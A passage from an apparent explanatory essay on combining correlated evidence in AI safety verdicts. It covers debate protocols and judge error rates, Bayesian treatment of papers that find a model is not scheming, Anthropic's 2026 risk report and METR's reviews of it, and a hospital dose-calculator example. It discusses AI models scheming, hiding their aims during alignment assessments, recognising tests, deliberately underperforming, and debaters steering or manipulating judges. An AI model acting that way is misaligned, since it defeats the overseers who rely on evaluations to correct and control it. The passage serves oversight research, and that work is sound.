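Bob can concentrate his rejections on one topic, so the rule covers shared blind spots as well as scattered errors. If questions about units make up less than ε of the total, he can reject every answer that assumes kilograms. Alice would then have to support the dose calculator with evidence that doesn't depend on the judge's beliefs about units, such as a record of what each clinic's scales display. But Bob can also reject correct answers, so any honest argument that depends on a few special judgements will fail.

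This rule is related to stability. Li and colleagues point out that if a verdict survives any fraction ε of wrong answers among its parts, its stability value is at most about 1/ε. For example, a verdict that can withstand errors in any 10% of its parts has a stability value of at most about 10.

### A small fraction of which questions?

The rule doesn't mean much until someone specifies which questions to measure the fraction over. Irving considers two sets, the questions people normally get and those that reach the judge in debates between trained debaters. The two sets can be extremely different.

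Suppose doctors judge 100,000 dosing questions in their ordinary work. They get all 500 questions about premature babies wrong and the rest right, so their error rate is 0.5%. A dishonest Alice could learn to steer debates towards premature babies until 80% of the questions that reach the doctors are about them. The doctors would then be wrong 80% of the time, even though their accuracy on each type of question had not changed. Irving concludes that being right on nearly all ordinary questions is not enough to make debate safe.

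Suppose Bob may reject 1% of questions. If the limit applies to ordinary questions, he can reject every question about premature babies. This stops a dishonest Alice, but it also prevents an honest Alice from using any judgement about premature babies, even a correct one. If the limit applies to the questions in debates, Bob can reject only one in 80 of those about premature babies, which barely hinders the dishonest Alice.

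Developers can learn which questions come up in debates by watching the trained debaters, but they may not know the ordinary mix of questions. In both cases, the judge's error rate is an assumption that the debate doesn't test.

Bob's rejection rule would also be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. The judge's side can ask Cliff whether to reject any question, then reset him so that he can't adapt to what happened earlier. A random sample of questions shows whether Cliff rejects too many. If the limit were 1% and Cliff rejected 40 out of 1,000 sampled questions, he would clearly be over it.

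This makes the rule consistent, but Cliff has to know in advance how he would treat every question that might come up. Irving would prefer to build the rule as the debate goes on. He doesn't know how, because different branches of the argument can lead to overlapping questions, so Bob can't simply divide his rejections among the branches.

In a comment on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε by experiment, since many of the most important questions have no known right answers to compare with the judge's. He also doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's rejections. He imagined a debate about one program, with a judge who can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. Bob could reject every question relevant to that program and stay far below the limit, because those questions are a tiny fraction of all possible questions about programs. Alice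 could then win only if she could prove her answer without the judge.

Irving replied that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as larger teams of experts who take longer. Comparing those answers with the judge's would give some idea of ε if the relevant mix of questions is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful for a task such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little, though he admitted that this second option "isn't amazing".

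His reply addresses how to choose ε but not the example of the computer programs, which seems to be the more serious objection. Almost any real claim depends on a tiny share of all the questions people answer, so a limit measured over a broad mix lets Bob block nearly everything. A narrower mix, such as questions about dosing software, gives Alice a chance, but the judge's error rate on those questions could be much higher than the average. Someone would have to measure that rate on the narrower mix, using cases whose answers are known.

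If ε is set to the largest value that still lets Alice win useful debates, it could be well below the judge's real error rate, and nothing in the debates would reveal this. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that the error rate also varies. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. A debater trained to win has a reason to look for ways to manipulate the judge, so an ε measured on rested judges in ordinary conversations may be too low for these debates.

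## Combining the checked parts into one verdict

Even if the judge is right about every part, someone still has to combine the results into a verdict. This is simple when the parts logically imply the top claim. For many large claims, though, each part only makes the top claim more or less likely, by an amount that depends on the evidence already counted from the other parts.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find a model isn't scheming and all assume the same theory of how models behave. The example shows how much can go wrong when combining findings into one verdict. It includes no numbers, so the numbers below are invented.

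### Ten papers and one framework

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, which is odds of 0.25. Each paper is certain to have a favourable result if the model isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of one if it is. Each favourable result therefore halves the odds, and ten independent ones reduce them to 0.25 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.00024, or a 0.02% chance of scheming.

Now add a 5% chance that the shared framework is wrong, in which case all ten papers come out favourable whether or not the model is scheming. The chance that a scheming model gets ten favourable results is then:

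0.95 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0509

The odds are 0.25 × 0.0509 = 0.0127, so the chance of scheming is about 1.3%. That is roughly 50 times the first answer, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the framework is wrong.

A quicker calculation adds 95% of 0.02% to 5% of the original 20%, which gives 1.0%. This is correct if 5% is the probability that the framework is wrong after seeing the results. Here 5% is the probability beforehand, and ten favourable results out of ten raise it to about 6%, because those results are certain if the framework is wrong but not if it is right.

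The same formula shows which further work would help:

| Evidence, all favourable | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten papers, one framework, 5% doubt | 1.3% |
| A hundred papers, same framework, 5% doubt | 1.2% |
| Ten papers, one framework, 2.5% doubt | 0.6% |
| Five papers on each of two unrelated frameworks, 5% doubt about each | 0.16% |

Adding ninety more papers barely reduces the risk, but dividing the original ten between two frameworks cuts it to an eighth, provided the frameworks fail independently.

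The 5% must also be the chance that the framework is wrong *if the model is scheming*, which could be much higher than the chance that it is wrong about models in general. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new model that learns gradient hacking, or manipulating its own training. All the papers that had ruled this out would then fail together. If the framework has a 50% chance of being wrong about a scheming model, the ten papers leave an 11% chance of scheming, about the same as a single paper would if its framework were certain to be right.

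### Where the correlations come from

Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of correlated uncertainty in research done by AI agents:

- The agents may share weights, architecture, training data or a reward model.
- The people who review the work have biases in common.
- The research itself reuses assumptions, methods and concepts.

Some of these links are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model. Others may be unknown to everyone. Comparing papers two at a time can also miss dependence that appears only in larger groups. AI agents can produce far more papers than people can, so there are more links to find.

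One response is to have an agent pick out a few key papers and base the verdict on those. That leaves fewer links to work out, but the verdict then depends on how well the agent chose.

Bowkis and colleagues think neither debate nor recursive reward modelling solves this problem yet. Debate usually splits a claim into a deductive argument, so correct verdicts on the subclaims settle the claim. By contrast, finding that paper 7 is sound only changes the probability that a model is scheming, and the size of that change depends on the other nine papers.

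Prover-estimator debate allows for correlation but still needs a deductive rule for combining the parts. In recursive reward modelling, a person could ask a helper to combine the findings. But to train that helper, someone has to recognise when findings have been combined well, which is what people needed help with.

Combining the parts also requires deciding how much weight each finding deserves. Researchers often study a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and then have to decide how far the results apply to ordinary models. Experts may disagree about this even after checking every line of the experiment.

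### Drawing the dependence as a network

Safety engineers have methods for combining dependent evidence. Bowkis and colleagues point to one in Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, which proposes using *Bayesian networks* to map how pieces of evidence are correlated. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means the first affects how likely the second is. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes with arrows leading into it. Once an analyst enters the evidence, a program updates the probabilities of the other nodes.

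For the ten papers, the network has a node for scheming, a node for the framework, and arrows from both to each paper. Scheming and the framework need one probability each, and each paper needs four, one for each combination of whether the model is scheming and whether the framework is right. That makes 42 numbers. Without the network, a joint distribution over the same 12 variables would need 4,095.

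The arrows can come from source tracing or a fault tree. The probabilities are harder to get. A reactor operator can take some from records of past failures, but nobody has a record of how often theories of AI behaviour turn out to be wrong, so that probability would be a judgement. A missing arrow is also an assumption, because the program treats the two nodes as having no direct link. An analyst who leaves out the framework node will get 0.02% even if the rest of the network is correct.

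Drawing a network is still useful when most of the numbers are guesses, because the analyst has to write the guesses down and can then change them one at a time to see which ones matter. Here, the doubt about the framework matters far more than the exact strength of any paper.

### Arguments with two supporting lines

In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Bev Littlewood and David Wright used a Bayesian network to analyse an idealised safety argument with two lines of support, one from testing the software and one from verifying it. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second line cut the remaining doubt to a third. But they also found that adding an entirely favourable second line can leave less confidence than the first line gave alone. They took no position on whether this happens with real experts and systems.

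The dose calculator shows how this can happen. Suppose that of 1,000 calculators, 900 are safe, 30 are dangerous because the specification is wrong, and 70 are dangerous for other reasons. The tests pass 90% of the safe ones, while a strict reviewer approves only 70% of them. The tests and the reviewer each let through 10% of those that are dangerous for other reasons, and every calculator with a wrong specification, because both rely on that specification.

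| Calculators left | Safe | Wrong specification | Other flaw | Share that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 900 | 30 | 70 | 90.0% |
| Tests pass | 810 | 30 | 7 | 95.6% |
| Reviewer approves | 630 | 30 | 7 | 94.5% |
| Both | 567 | 30 | 0.7 | 94.9% |

Each check is good evidence by itself. But after the tests pass, most of the remaining dangerous calculators have a wrong specification, and the strict reviewer is more likely to approve one of those than a safe one. The chance that the calculator is safe therefore falls from 95.6% to 94.9% when the reviewer approves it. Someone who treated the two checks as independent would calculate 97.6%.

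The drop is small, and the hospital should conclude that the approval is almost no evidence about the specification. That doesn't mean the hospital would be better off without the reviewer, who removes nearly all the calculators with other flaws.

To combine two lines of evidence properly, an analyst needs to know how often the second is favourable when the first is, separately for cases where the claim is true and cases where it is false. The hospital could get these figures by running both checks on the same set of calculators, some sound and some deliberately flawed. For a one-off claim about a new AI model, there may be no comparable set of cases, and the figures again come from judgement.

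### Reporting a range

When we don't know how the parts depend on each other, the verdict can be a range of probabilities. For any claim whose parts must all be true, we can calculate this range from the probability of each part alone, using the Fréchet bounds described earlier.

Ranges for accumulated evidence are often much wider. Using the numbers for the ten papers, and assuming nothing about how their results depend on one another in a scheming model, the chance of scheming could be anywhere from 0% to 11%. Even the 11% limit generously assumes that an innocent model always gets favourable results. If each paper were instead favourable 80% of the time for an innocent model and 40% of the time for a scheming one, a single favourable paper would still halve the odds of scheming. But ten favourable results together might be common for scheming models and almost impossible for innocent ones,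 so the chance of scheming could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

A useful range requires some limit on the dependence. For instance, researchers might agree that if the model is scheming, the chance that the framework is wrong is between 1% and 20%. The first version of the example then gives a chance of scheming between 0.3% and 4.8%. The limits come from experience with similar frameworks, if there is any. Otherwise, people set the limits and should have to defend them.

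Such a range can be enough to make a decision. If a company will deploy a model only when the chance of scheming is below 0.1%, every number in the range rules out deployment. If the threshold is 1%, the range isn't enough to decide whether to deploy, and the next step is to test the framework.

### What carried the verdict on Anthropic's models

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on catastrophic risks from its models and rated the risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

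Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight main claims. The third is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across the board, and so far undetected, is "very unlikely". Four lines of support lead to it:

| Line of support | How unlikely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to cause misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
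| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Four moderate findings can add up to a strong one, but how strong depends on which assumptions they share. One assumption they may share is the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them. The alignment assessment has a similar weakness, because a model that can hide its aims might hide them during the assessment.

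To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose an "unlikely" divides the odds by 4 and a "somewhat unlikely" divides them by 2. If the four lines are independent, together they divide the odds by 64. If there is instead a 10% chance that a badly misaligned model could fool both the first and last lines, they divide the odds by only about 26. With a 10% chance that it could fool all four, they divide the odds by about 9.

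Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that a model may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. It also lists *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which could affect many tests at once.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than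 the public evidence suggested.

If we remove one line of support at a time, as with the intelligence on Iraq, the METR verdict mostly holds without the safeguards or the alignment evidence, but probably not without the limits on capability. The verdict is therefore a poor guide to the next model, since developers are working to remove those limits. Evidence about capability also isn't fully separate from the question of covert behaviour, because a model that deliberately did badly on tests would look less capable than it was.

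Counting Anthropic and METR as two independent checks would also be a mistake. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find weak reasoning more easily than missing or faulty data. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had much better access, because Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI speeding up AI research, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the word "low" in both documents would miss that disagreement. The blogger makes a related point about the same part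 of Anthropic's report, where the rating stayed at "low" but with less conviction, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy for its models.

### Proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to get better at combining correlated evidence. They are proposals for future research, with no results yet.

One proposal, called *compactification*, is to replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture what it found. To score the new studies, a separate agent would read only them and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. People could then check a handful of studies instead of thousands, with far fewer links between them.

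A serious weakness of the scoring is that if the original papers share a false assumption, the new studies will score best by reproducing the conclusions that follow from it. A few studies help much more if some test what the others take for granted. In the ten-paper example, suppose one experiment has an 80% chance of exposing a wrong framework and never rejects a right one. If the framework passes, the 5% chance that it is wrong falls to about 1%, and the chance of scheming falls from 1.3% to about 0.3%, a much larger reduction than the ninety extra papers produced.

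Another proposal is to test how well AI agents forecast sets of correlated events. The test has to score combinations of outcomes, because scores on single events can't reveal mistakes about how the events depend on each other. Testing checkers one at a time has the same limitation.

These tests seem worth running because they take few resources and have clear answers. A bad result would be a strong reason not to let an agent write a safety verdict, but a good result would be weaker evidence in the agent's favor. Events with known outcomes tend to have familiar shared causes, such as a recession that hurts many companies, and an agent can learn those from history. It may have no similar history to learn from for the assumptions behind new safety research. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research projects completed after an agent's training data ends, which would be closer to the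 real task.

They also want new methods of supervision that handle correlated parts directly. Researchers could try these methods on questions that experts can answer and other people can't, and whose parts depend on each other, then measure how much each method helps the non-experts. In a related proposal, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. To test how well the second team handles correlated errors, the most useful error to hide would be one false assumption behind many otherwise sound papers. The second team should then have to give a probability for the top claim, because it could find nothing wrong with any paper and still be far too confident in the claim.

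### Writing the verdict on the dose calculator

The hospital doesn't need to wait for any of this. It can write its verdict in six steps:

1. State the combination rule and everything it needs, including the conditions that nobody listed at first, such as the unit of weight.
2. Group the checks by what they rely on. Three checks that trace back to one specification give that specification no extra support.
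3. Estimate the shared causes first, then each remaining subclaim on the assumption that everything before it is true.
4. Repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest figures that someone is prepared to defend.
5. Remove each main support in turn, and note which ones would change the verdict.
6. Write down the scope, the range, the supports that matter most, and what should reopen the question.

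Suppose the staff estimate a 4% to 30% chance that some clinic weighs in pounds. If every clinic uses kilograms, each of the five subclaims has a 1% chance of being false, and nobody knows how those failures overlap. The chance that all five are true is then between 95% and 99%. Multiplying by the chance that every clinic uses kilograms gives a range from about 67% (0.70 × 0.95) to 95% (0.96 × 0.99).

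Most of that width comes from the units, so the hospital sends someone to look at the scales in every clinic. The visits turn up the clinic that uses pounds. The hospital bars it from using the calculator for now, and for the other clinics the range narrows to 95–99%. Step 5 shows that the formula and the expected test results both depend on one pharmacist's reading of the reference book, so a second pharmacist reading it independently would be the most useful next check. None of the subclaims covers kidney function, and no reviewer treats newborns, so the verdict has to exclude both groups of patients:

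> The calculator is safe for weights in kilograms, except for newborns and patients with failing kidneys, whom we have not assessed. We put the chance that this is true at 95–99%, based on our own estimates of the remaining risks. The verdict depends most on our visits to the clinics' scales and on one pharmacist's reading of the reference book. The outlying clinic must not use the calculator until it has metric scales. We will reopen this verdict if any clinic changes its scales, if the formula or code changes, or if anyone reports a wrong dose.
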